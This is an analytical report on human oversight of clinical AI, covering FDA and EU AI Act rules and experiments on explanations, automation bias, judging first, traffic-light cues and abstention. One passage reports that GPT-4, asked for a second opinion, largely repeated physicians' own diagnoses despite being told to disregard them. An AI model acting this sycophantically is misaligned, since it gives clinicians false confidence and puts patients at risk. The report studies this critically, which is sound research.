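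One old article from an aviation body is weak support for a claim about how urgency affects doctors, but the exclusion would still follow from the fact that checking takes time. Cooley is right that doctors already act on urgent information they cannot verify, such as a potassium result from the laboratory. But the software that produces that result from the analyser's signal is also a device, so FDA isn't holding the sepsis alarm to an unusual standard.

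### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

European law approaches the matter from the other side. Criterion 4 is a condition for escaping device regulation, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act imposes duties on high-risk systems that remain regulated. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of 27 July 2026. People who oversee such a system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

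1. understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for malfunctions and unexpected performance;
2. remain aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

A pharmacist who oversees the antibiotic program, for instance, would need to know that the program is less reliable in very thin patients, and to notice if it began suggesting unusually high doses. She would have to read "44 mL per minute" as an estimate rather than a measurement. If the laboratory's data feed failed, she would need a way to switch the program off without leaving patients' orders unprocessed. The second item, awareness of automation bias, is an unusual kind of ability because she could know about the bias and still fall for it.

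None of the five clearly requires that a reviewer be able to check the basis of an individual recommendation. Article 14 of the AI Act mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account when enabling people to interpret the output. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* interprets the Act as obliging clinical systems to explain their reasoning, which goes further than Article 14 does.

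In other respects, Article 14 requires more than Criterion 4. It covers the system's operation over time as well as single recommendations, and it makes no exception for urgent decisions. The provider of a high-risk sepsis alarm must make effective oversight possible, with measures that suit the risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

The Act divides this work between the provider, which develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital. The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the antibiotic program, the provider might display the date of every input and include a button for rejecting the dose. It might leave the hospital to appoint a pharmacist, train her and limit the number of orders she reviews in an hour. The built-in measures then depend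 on how much time the hospital gives her, which the provider does not control, because she won't read the dates if she has only ten seconds per order.

These duties will not bind medical device makers until 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, because the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in 2026. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, they will cover AI devices that need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that examines certain products before sale. That includes the vast majority of AI medical devices. Manufacturers will have to meet the AI Act's requirements as well as the EU's device regulations, although the amendment allows the Commission to limit duplicate requirements.

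A separate proposal could remove most of these duties for medical devices before the date arrives. On 16 December 2025, the Commission proposed a revision of the device regulations that would also move medical devices to a different section of an annex to the AI Act. Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich (2026) explain in *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?* that the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would then no longer apply directly to these devices. The Commission would instead have to introduce high-risk AI requirements under the device regulations, taking those in the AI Act into account, so human oversight could still be required there, in different wording. The European Parliament had sought the same move in the Omnibus, but the final compromise left it out. Lawmakers had not yet adopted the separate proposal when Taylor Wessing described it after the Omnibus agreement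 of May 2026.

### Whether explanations help

Developers often try to make a system's output reviewable by adding an explanation. Some systems show a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the output. Others show similar past cases or describe reasons in text.

*Nature Medicine* published a large experiment on such explanations on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. The preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes tests of 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Each participant judged 12 photographs of skin, once with the AI's help and once without. The help always included the AI's prediction and confidence level, and the researchers randomly assigned participants to receive these alone or with a heat map, similar images or a text written by an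 LLM. They also varied whether participants made their own judgement before or after seeing the AI's prediction.

The lay people had to tell melanoma from a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. With the AI's help, their average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how each form of help changed accuracy, in percentage points.

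| Form of help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With LLM text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The text made lay people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. This helped them overall because the AI was right far more often than wrong. If the effects were the same with a less accurate AI, the text would do more harm than good when the AI was right less than about 61% of the time. A rise in average accuracy is also poor evidence that people reviewed the predictions, because someone who copied every prediction without looking at the photographs would have scored 83.3%, well above the participants' average.

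The physicians had a harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, drawn from a wide range of skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without its help, the physicians' first choice was correct in only 11.5% of cases, and with it, that rate rose by 21.5 points on average. The gain was largest with the bare prediction (25.8 points) and smallest with the LLM text (17.7 points), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same two figures from the published article.

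Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience based on expertise. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The physicians identified only about one disease in nine, so they had few correct answers to lose, and replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would not have lowered their score. Their accuracy with help also stayed far below the AI's own, so they may have resisted bad advice partly because they made limited use of any advice. It is more persuasive that 320 medical students relied more on the AI than the physicians did on the same task.

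The physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better with LLM text than without AI. But when the AI's view came first, the text increased by 19 percentage points the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right. Final accuracy did not depend on whether the AI's view came first or second. The physicians saw only photographs, without the history or examination that would normally help them catch an error.

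A different form of explanation worked better in radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. One group worked alone, while the others received advice from GPT-4, an older LLM, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. Neither of the other formats clearly improved accuracy.

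When the list's top diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the reasons given were also wrong. With step-by-step reasoning, they followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time. This result raises a concern about FDA's Criterion 3, which favours a list over a single answer. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five may look complete and discourage doctors from considering other diagnoses.

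The researchers attribute the success of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists being better able to spot errors, but their figures only partly support this. Radiologists who received a single diagnosis with little or no explanation followed wrong advice 25% to 31% of the time, so step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help radiologists catch errors. The advice itself was also better. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis in a list. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but disappeared when the researchers compared only cases in which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

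Other studies also had mixed results. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that adding explanations to AI support raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, by 2.8 percentage points. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians trying to recognise genetic syndromes from faces found the AI support useful, but it had little effect on their diagnoses.

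Clinicians' opinions of an explanation are easier to collect than evidence that it protects patients. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes a study of treatment advice for sepsis in which explanations made clinicians rate the AI as more useful and feel more confident. Whether that would help or endanger patients depends on whether the advice was right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviewed studies of clinicians and found a positive effect on decision-making in 23 of the 34 that measured it. Only six measured safety, of which two found a benefit and two found harm.

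An explanation is more useful for review when it points the reviewer to something she can verify. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that a doctor examining the bowel with a camera may need to see where the lesion is and which features suggest competing diagnoses, while a pathologist may need to trace the result to visible tissue features. Heat maps often don't give the reviewer something she can check. They may highlight a broad area rather than a precise structure, and some kinds change substantially after a tiny change to the image, according to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*.

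### Checking advice from an opaque model

On one view, nobody can independently review advice from a model with too many learned parameters to check by hand. The doctor must know the basis of a recommendation to review it, but an opaque model's basis is a calculation she cannot follow. She can therefore only trust the model or ignore it. An explanation does not solve this problem, because a separate method may have produced it afterwards. In the skin experiment, an LLM wrote reasons for another model's predictions, so the reasons could sound plausible without being the ones that led to the predictions.

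A reviewer can check the conclusion against the patient without following the model's reasoning. Doctors routinely do this with each other. A consultant who hears a junior's diagnosis examines the patient, orders a test and decides whether the diagnosis fits. Similarly, Orson Xu, who led the skin study, says in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's against her own training, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

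The dispute depends largely on what "basis" means. The objection succeeds if it means the model's internal calculation, but the reply may succeed if it means the facts about the patient and the medical knowledge that support the conclusion. FDA leans towards the second meaning in its recommendations, which allow for machine learning and call for a summary of the method rather than a way to trace every step. But FDA also wants professionals to understand how the logic applied to the individual patient, which is difficult to show for an opaque model.

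Even on the second meaning, the reply works only if the reviewer can get evidence that doesn't come from the model, knows how to judge it and has time to do so. Common tasks differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| Task | What the reviewer can check against | Does the reply hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic dose | Drug label, current weight, kidney test | Yes |
| Mark on a scan | The marked area | Yes, if a trained eye can see the finding |
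| No mark on a scan | The whole scan | Only if she reads all of it |
| Diagnosis of a rash | Appearance, history, further tests | Yes, if she knows the disease |
| LLM summary of a patient's record | The record | Yes, but checking takes much of the time that the summary saves |
| Sepsis alarm | Examination, then test results | Partly, because some results come too late |
| Risk of death within a year | Nothing yet | No |

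The skin experiment shows why the reviewer's knowledge matters. A physician who would rarely recognise a disease unaided has little basis for checking the AI's diagnosis, however much time she has. A dermatologist looking at the same photograph may be able to review the diagnosis properly.

Predictions are the clearest example of output that a reviewer cannot verify. Suppose an opaque model gives a patient a 12% risk of dying in the year after a transplant. The doctor can check that the model used the right age and test results, but she cannot confirm the 12% by examining the patient. The outcome will not confirm it either, because a patient with a 12% risk may live or die. A hospital could test the model as a whole by following 1,000 patients with that score and seeing whether about 120 of them died within that year, but the doctor would then be relying on the test rather than on her own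 review of the case.

Review is harder when the model detects something that the doctor cannot see. Zewe also reports that in the skin study, the AI tended to do better than people when signs of disease were subtle, while people did better with atypical symptoms or unexpected features in the image. A doctor can therefore catch some of the AI's mistakes by looking at the patient. But when the AI flags a mole that looks harmless to her, looking again won't tell her whether it has found an early cancer or made an error. If she rejects every finding she can't see for herself, she loses the AI's help in the cases where it would have been most useful, and if she accepts them all, she is relying primarily on the software. For a mole, a biopsy can settle the question, though it leaves a small wound.

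## Accepting wrong advice

A reviewer may have everything she needs to catch a wrong recommendation and still accept it. Automation bias, or over-reliance on the software, is one explanation. It can lead to a commission error, in which the reviewer follows wrong advice, or an omission error, in which she misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

Machines that record a patient's heartbeat often print a suggested diagnosis, and clinicians can make commission errors by accepting a wrong one. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted an incorrect computer diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with drugs to steady the rhythm and prevent blood clots. Anti-clotting drugs can cause serious bleeding.

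Omission errors occur in breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the study does not measure how often this happens in ordinary screening. But *The message matters* reports that earlier experiments found the same pattern. Compared with reading without prompts, readers missed fewer cancers when a prompt marked them correctly and more when the system failed.

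### When accepting an error is not automation bias

A pharmacist can accept wrong advice without over-relying on the program that gave it. Suppose the laboratory mixes up two blood samples, so an antibiotic dosing program suggests too high a dose. The pharmacist compares the dose with the drug's label, sees nothing odd about the patient's weight or kidney test, and releases it. A colleague who calculated the dose by hand from the same test would have made the same mistake. Her trust was justified because the program had a good record and she made the checks the case called for. If she had released the dose without checking it, she would have been over-relying on the program, even though the patient would have been no worse off.

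Researchers therefore can't tell from the outcome of a case whether the reviewer's trust was justified. They can ask reviewers for their reasons, although people don't always know why they changed their minds. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When residents changed their rating, their reasons were fairly evenly mixed: some had overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, some trusted the AI more than their first judgement, and others gave another reason or no clear one. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. A resident who looks again at a highlighted spot is using the AI to review the image, but one who only feels more confident may not have looked again.

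Some reviewers accept a wrong recommendation because they don't know enough to spot the error. A doctor who has never learned that a certain antibiotic builds up in patients with weak kidneys may approve an excessive dose, but she would have ordered the same dose without the program.

Some clinicians follow advice that they don't believe. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists with software that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Better judgement of the software's reliability would not prevent the resulting unnecessary scans, because these radiologists would already doubt the mark.

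Any false information can mislead a doctor, whether it comes from a program, a colleague or a referral letter. To show that a program's advice is especially misleading, researchers would have to give people the same false information from another source and compare the results.

### Acceptance rate and loss of accuracy

Real errors are too rare and scattered to study easily, so researchers usually plant wrong advice among realistic cases. They then count how often people accept it, or compare people's accuracy with and without the advice. The two measures can give opposite impressions. Suppose the antibiotic program suggests a wrong dose for ten patients, and a trainee and a specialist each review all ten.

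| | Right without the program | Wrong doses accepted | Right with the program | Acceptance rate | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 2 of 10 | 8 | 2 of 10 | 80% | None |
| Specialist | 9 of 10 | 5 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 40 points |

The trainee accepts more wrong doses, but she would have chosen the wrong dose for eight of the ten patients without the program. The specialist accepts fewer, but four of her patients would have received the right dose without it. A hospital needs the acceptance rate to know how many of the program's errors will get past a reviewer, and the loss of accuracy to know how much damage the program does when it is wrong.

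The trainee may still have followed the wrong advice instead of using her own judgement, even though her accuracy didn't fall. Like that of the physicians in the skin experiment, her accuracy was already low, so it had little room to fall.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, obtained both measures from the same people. They asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The software warned about the unsafe drug in some cases and gave no warnings in others. In the rest, it gave no warning about the unsafe drug but falsely warned about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and instructed them to always check the built-in drug reference.

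| | No software | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students missed the unsafe drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Students left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The two measures are close for the false warnings. Students obeyed 64.3% of them, and the software accounts for almost all of these errors (56.9 percentage points) because students seldom left out the safe drug unprompted. The gap is much larger for the unsafe drugs. Students missed 77.8% of these when the software gave no warning, but they also missed 49.1% without any software. The increase was 28.7 points, so the 77.8% rate overstates automation bias, and much of the failure came from what the students didn't know or didn't look up.

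Even that increase may overstate the effect of a missing alert, because whenever the faulty software failed to flag the unsafe drug, it also gave a false warning about another. Some students may have stopped looking because they thought the software had already found the problem.

Researchers can also record each person's answer before and after the advice and count changes from right to wrong. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of 74 studies from health care and other fields, includes one such study, which found that clinicians abandoned a correct decision for wrong advice in 6% of cases. This method excludes people who were wrong from the start, but it can't be used when advice appears before the doctor has formed an opinion, as it does in many hospital systems.

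Goddard and colleagues found that decision support improved performance in most studies, but that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect decision by 26%. This increase is relative, so a 20% risk would become about 25%. Lyell and colleagues found a much larger effect for false warnings, with the error rate rising almost ninefold. The review by Goddard and colleagues predates assistants built on LLMs.

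### The trial by Qazi and colleagues

Qazi and colleagues tested such an assistant in a randomised trial in Pakistan between 20 June and 15 August 2025. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reports on 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, including what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. This training should have made them better prepared than most doctors to notice a bad answer.

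Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional medical resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's recommendations unchanged and 22 to receive recommendations with errors deliberately inserted in three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

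Three physicians scored the participants' reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The group with unchanged recommendations averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

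The physicians' final diagnoses also scored lower with planted errors in the recommendations (76.1%) than with unchanged recommendations (90.5%), an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points. These scores include partial credit, so they are not quite the share of correct diagnoses. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative nine and a wrong one none.

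The average probably understates the harm done by each error, because three of the six cases in the second group contained none. If the physicians in both groups did equally well on those three, the difference on the other three would have been about 28 points. The planted errors also could not have misled anyone who never read the recommendations.

The trial had no group working without the AI, so it can't show how far the errors lowered physicians' scores below what they would have scored alone. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, treats a wider gap between the two groups' scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But the comparison group received error-free advice, which may have raised its score, so the gap combines any benefit from good advice with any harm from bad advice.

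If the same physicians would have averaged 78% with conventional resources only, the unchanged recommendations would have raised their average by about seven points and the flawed set would have lowered it by about five. If they would have averaged only 70%, even the flawed set would have raised their average slightly, because its three sound recommendations would have helped more than the three wrong ones hurt. The difference between the groups would be the same in both cases.

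The trial also provides little evidence about the value of the training because, as Sánchez points out, every participant had completed the course. The training may have reduced the effect of the errors considerably or not at all, but the errors still affected these physicians.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that the effect resembles the known harm of inaccurate information from any source. Researchers could probably have lowered the physicians' scores by planting the same errors in a textbook or a specialist's letter. If so, the trial confirms that wrong information harms diagnosis but doesn't show that physicians defer to AI in particular.

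An experiment that Sánchez cites supports this reply. Physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The Pakistani trial did not include this comparison. The result suggests that doctors who follow a wrong diagnosis may trust software no more than they trust each other.

The objection is weaker for omission errors. The breast-screening readers who missed cancers while using AI were not given false information about those cancers. An unmarked scan suggests no cancer only to someone who expects the software to mark cancers, so reliance on the software must be part of why the readers missed them.

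Whether a doctor would have believed a colleague just as readily makes no difference to the patient, but it matters for prevention. If doctors accept false information from any source, a habit of checking important claims will do more good than a warning about AI. A program's errors can also affect more patients than a colleague's, because a faulty program can repeat the same error in every hospital that uses it.

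### Inexperience, difficulty and time pressure

Of the factors that make clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, inexperience has the clearest evidence. In another experiment described by Sánchez, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers showed them suggested ratings that appeared to come from an AI but were planted. These suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

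Experience therefore reduced the effect, but it remained large. However, these figures have the same limitation as those from the Pakistani trial. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes clear that the higher rates come from readings with correct advice rather than unaided readings. Inexperienced readers may have benefited more from correct advice, which would exaggerate how much wrong advice harmed their performance.

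Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with aneurysm detection software and once without. The software put at least one false mark on half of the scans. The three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only seven of 30 with it. They also recommended 21 further MRI scans with the software, compared with nine without it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software. Three readers per group is very few, but the comparison with unaided readings shows the effect of the false marks themselves. The software also helped the inexperienced readers find every real aneurysm, compared with 69% without it.

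The evidence is mixed on whether harder tasks make people more likely to accept wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved overall performance but led readers to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. Lyell and colleagues gave their students short cases with six pieces of information and long ones with 17, and found no difference in automation bias. But the long cases may not have been much harder, because unaided students missed the unsafe drug about equally often in both. Lyell and colleagues also cite a study of general practitioners in which harder cases lowered unaided accuracy without making doctors more likely to follow wrong advice.

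A hard case could make a doctor more likely to accept wrong advice from the software, because she has no firm opinion of her own, or less likely, because she knows the case is hard and takes more care. Cases can also be hard in different ways. With enough time, a doctor can check each medicine on a long list in a reference book, but more time may not help her identify an ambiguous cell in a tissue sample.

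Time pressure seems the most obvious cause of accepting wrong advice, and the FDA relies on this reasoning when it continues to regulate software for urgent decisions as a device. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* lists heavy workload and limited time among the conditions that make automation bias more likely. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when they are doing several tasks at once, at the end of a shift, and when the system has generally been reliable. Both works summarise other research, and neither measures the effect of a deadline.

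The experiments described above don't fill this gap. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students with a dose calculation and found no effect on automation bias, but the students had plenty of time afterwards and could still see their half-finished orders on the screen. In the Pakistani trial, both groups had the same 75 minutes. The radiologists in the aneurysm study read faster with the software, averaging 136 seconds instead of 179, although nobody hurried them. Some of the inexperienced readers may have saved time by checking less. But the most experienced readers also became faster, and the software's false marks did not mislead them, so speed alone is poor evidence of over-reliance.

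Hospitals want reliable software, but reliability can also cause automation bias. Lyell and colleagues note that highly accurate automation tends to increase over-reliance, which makes people less able to catch the remaining errors. Suppose the antibiotic program makes 20 errors in 1,000 doses and a watchful pharmacist catches 18, so two wrong doses reach patients. If the developer then reduces the errors to five, but the pharmacist has grown so used to correct doses that she catches only two, three wrong doses reach patients.

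## Interface designs meant to keep clinicians thinking for themselves

Telling reviewers to check the software's advice may not be enough to make them do it. The Australian students who followed false warnings had been told to check the drug reference every time. Some designers therefore try to make the interface itself prompt clinicians to think. For the thin 80-year-old whose recorded weight is out of date, the antibiotic program could show its dose at once, only after the doctor has studied the case, or only after the doctor has entered a dose. It could also put a yellow light beside its dose or leave the field blank. Researchers have tested versions of all these designs.

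### The AI's view before or after the clinician's

People who see an answer before making up their minds tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who first sees an AI suggestion of pneumonia may look for signs of it and overlook those of a blood clot in the lung. If she lists the possibilities herself first, she can compare the AI's suggestion with her own list. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, and made little difference when they saw them afterwards. Doctors may be reluctant to give up a diagnosis once they have made it.

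*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was GPT-4 with detailed instructions for comparing its analysis with the physician's.

In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted the case into the chat and read five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before writing their own answers. The other 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference works, then pasted in the case and their answers. The AI returned its own analysis and a table of all the proposed diagnoses. The table showed whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, and listed the evidence for and against it. The physicians then had to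 keep or revise their answers. The AI-first group could also request such a table.

Graders who did not know where the answers came from gave physicians an average of 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI's input came first and 82% when it came second. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's initial answers, so a second look at the case may explain part of that group's gain. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored about nine points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 16).

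One possible reason is that the AI's second opinion was not independent. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had read them first, and 3% of the time when it had not. This happened even though the AI was instructed to disregard the physician's answers. LLMs tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. A physician who asks for a second opinion may therefore get back part of her own and feel more certain without good reason. A developer could avoid this by running the AI's analysis before it receives the physician's answer and hiding the result until she has finished.

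Physicians averaged 631 seconds per case when the AI went first and 688 when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the AI-second group did not follow the procedure. Without them, that group averaged 723 seconds, 92 more than the AI-first group, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. For a doctor with 20 cases as complex as these, having the AI go second would add about 19 minutes with those six physicians included, or 31 without them.

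The trial included no planted errors, and the AI alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it (the paper gives both 87% and 90%), so following its advice was usually a good strategy. Among the 146 AI-second cases, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 after the physician saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. These results help a hospital choose an order when the AI is good, but provide little evidence about which order would better protect a patient from bad advice.

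### Requiring a judgement before the answer appears

The physicians in the AI-second group had to write down an answer before they could see the AI's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a family of designs that make people think through a problem before they can accept a machine's solution. Hiding the AI's answer on screen until the reviewer enters her own makes her examine the evidence herself. It also lets her see when she and the AI disagree, which she might never discover if she read the AI's answer first.

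Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this design with an AI that gradually failed. They describe their 48 German-speaking participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents, and 11 were more experienced doctors. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, aided by two visual displays of the sound. The instructions stated that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

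Half the participants saw the AI's verdict just before each recording. The other half first listened to the recording as often as they liked and entered a classification and their confidence in it. They saw the verdict only after that, and could then replay the recording and change their answer.

The researchers had edited the AI's verdicts by hand. The edited verdicts were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the pictures and sound also came from different recordings, as a further clue that something was wrong.

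Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when the AI-first group averaged 65% and the judge-first group 52%, roughly the score expected from guessing. Yet the judge-first group's initial answers, entered before they saw the AI's verdict, did not get significantly worse over the four blocks. These participants were still about as good at judging heart sounds by themselves, but they gave up correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

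Few participants realised that the AI was failing, even though it had been wrong ten times in a row by the time the researchers questioned them. Only six of the 48, three in each group, reported noticing the decline without a specific prompt. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said that it had become less reliable.

The two groups' scores were unlikely to have diverged over the four blocks by chance, but the evidence for the gap in the last block alone is weaker. Individual scores varied so widely that the 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about −2 to 27 points. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that judging first protects people from a failing AI, but only weak evidence that it makes them more vulnerable.

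Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants abandoned correct answers they had worked out themselves because they doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the judge-first group, confidence in the initial answers fell by the third block, even though these answers were no less accurate, while trust in the AI did not clearly fall until the fourth. The 96% accuracy figure may have contributed. A participant who heard a murmur where the AI reported a normal heart knew that one of them was wrong, and she had read that the AI was wrong only 4% of the time. She was never told the correct answer, so after several disagreements she could conclude either that the AI was failing or that she was bad at the task. On average, participants rated their own skill at listening to hearts as only middling.

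On a ward, a doctor would have more than a recording to go on, because she could ask the patient about breathlessness or order an ultrasound scan of the heart. Few real systems would decline to 0% accuracy within 40 cases, but a smaller decline might be even harder to notice. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the wrong verdicts in the last block from that of the mismatched pictures. Tiredness may also have affected the results, because every participant went through the blocks in the same order.

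Schlicker and colleagues expect doctors to take longer when they make their own judgment before seeing the AI's, but don't say how much longer. They suggest that judging first may help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, which could fade if they leave the task to the AI.

The recorded first answers could also help a hospital detect a failing AI, even if no doctor notices anything. Suppose doctors alone judge 75% of heart sounds correctly, the AI judges 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on about 70% of the sounds. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, agreement will also fall to 50%, and anyone who compares the two sets of answers will see the drop. If the doctors see the AI's answer first, many will follow it, and agreement could stay high while the AI gets worse.

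### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

A doctor reviewing many recommendations cannot give each one the same attention. Accuracy cues are meant to show her which ones need it most. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who also ran the Pakistani trial of planted errors, tested two such cues in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (preprint, June 2026).

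All 72 participants had received training in AI. They assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six. Each session lasted about 75 minutes, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva.

The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, which was meant to give them a realistic idea of how often it is right. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, both based on the average of three LLMs from different model families. Physicians could then accept green recommendations fairly quickly and spend more time on red ones.

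Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). As in the team's earlier trial, the graders did not know which group each answer came from.

The abstract reports a single average for all six cases, so it is unclear whether the cues helped with the wrong advice, the correct advice or both. If they made no difference to the three correct recommendations, the gain on the three flawed ones would be about 15 points. But the average would be almost the same if physicians gained 20 points on the flawed recommendations and lost five on the correct ones. This could happen if, for example, a yellow light led them to reject or ignore correct advice, which is known as underreliance.

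The difference would matter to a hospital, because in practice far fewer than half of the recommendations should be wrong. Cues that raise scores by 20 points when a recommendation is wrong and lower them by five when it is right would improve the average score in a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong. On a ward where only one in ten is wrong, the same cues would lower the average by 2.5 points.

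The lights may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. When researchers insert a mistake into good advice, other LLMs have a good chance of spotting it. But models trained on similar text may make the same natural errors, and the same wrong record can mislead all of them. If the thin 80-year-old's record wrongly lists his weight as 80 kg, three more models would probably approve the standard dose, and the green light would give the doctor another reason not to weigh him.

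Because the same physicians saw both cues, the trial cannot show which one helped. The heart-sound study gives some reason to be wary of the general accuracy figure, because its participants also had one and it gave no information about the recordings on which the AI was failing. A benchmark score has the same weakness if a ward's patients differ from the benchmark's cases.

Reading a coloured light takes only a moment. Most of the added time comes from the checks that a yellow or red light prompts. The abstract does not report how long physicians spent on each case.

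### Withholding predictions that may be wrong

A wrong answer can still influence a clinician even with a red light beside it. With abstention, which machine learning researchers call selective prediction, the system withholds its output when it is unsure and leaves the case to the clinician. Researchers have mostly evaluated this in simulations, which assume that clinicians who are told the AI has withheld its prediction will decide as they would without AI.

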